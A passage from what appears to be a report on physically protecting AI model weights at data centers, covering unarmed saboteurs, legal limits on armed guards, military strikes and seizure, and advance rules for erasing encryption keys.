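A state may forbid the rifles the guards would need, and the NRC can override such bans only for certain nuclear licensees. A saboteur with tools but no weapon can do great damage before anyone is in danger. An owner that needs to stop such a saboteur by force should ask for police officers at the site or for a change in the law.

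### Attack by a state

No private guard force can stop an army or drones like those that hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guard followed those strikes with a target list naming dozens of facilities run by American companies, including Microsoft and Google (Balents, 2026). A company that keeps weights in a region exposed to such attacks needs a working copy elsewhere.

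The risk of seizure is different, because an army that takes a building intact may also get the weights. Guards can still raise the alarm in time for the machines to erase their keys. Staff at a site abroad should not have to decide whether to erase them with soldiers at the door, as the employees in Myanmar might have had to. The company can set the rule in advance and let someone in another country give the order. It should also check local law, since destroying the keys might be a crime if the soldiers have a court order.
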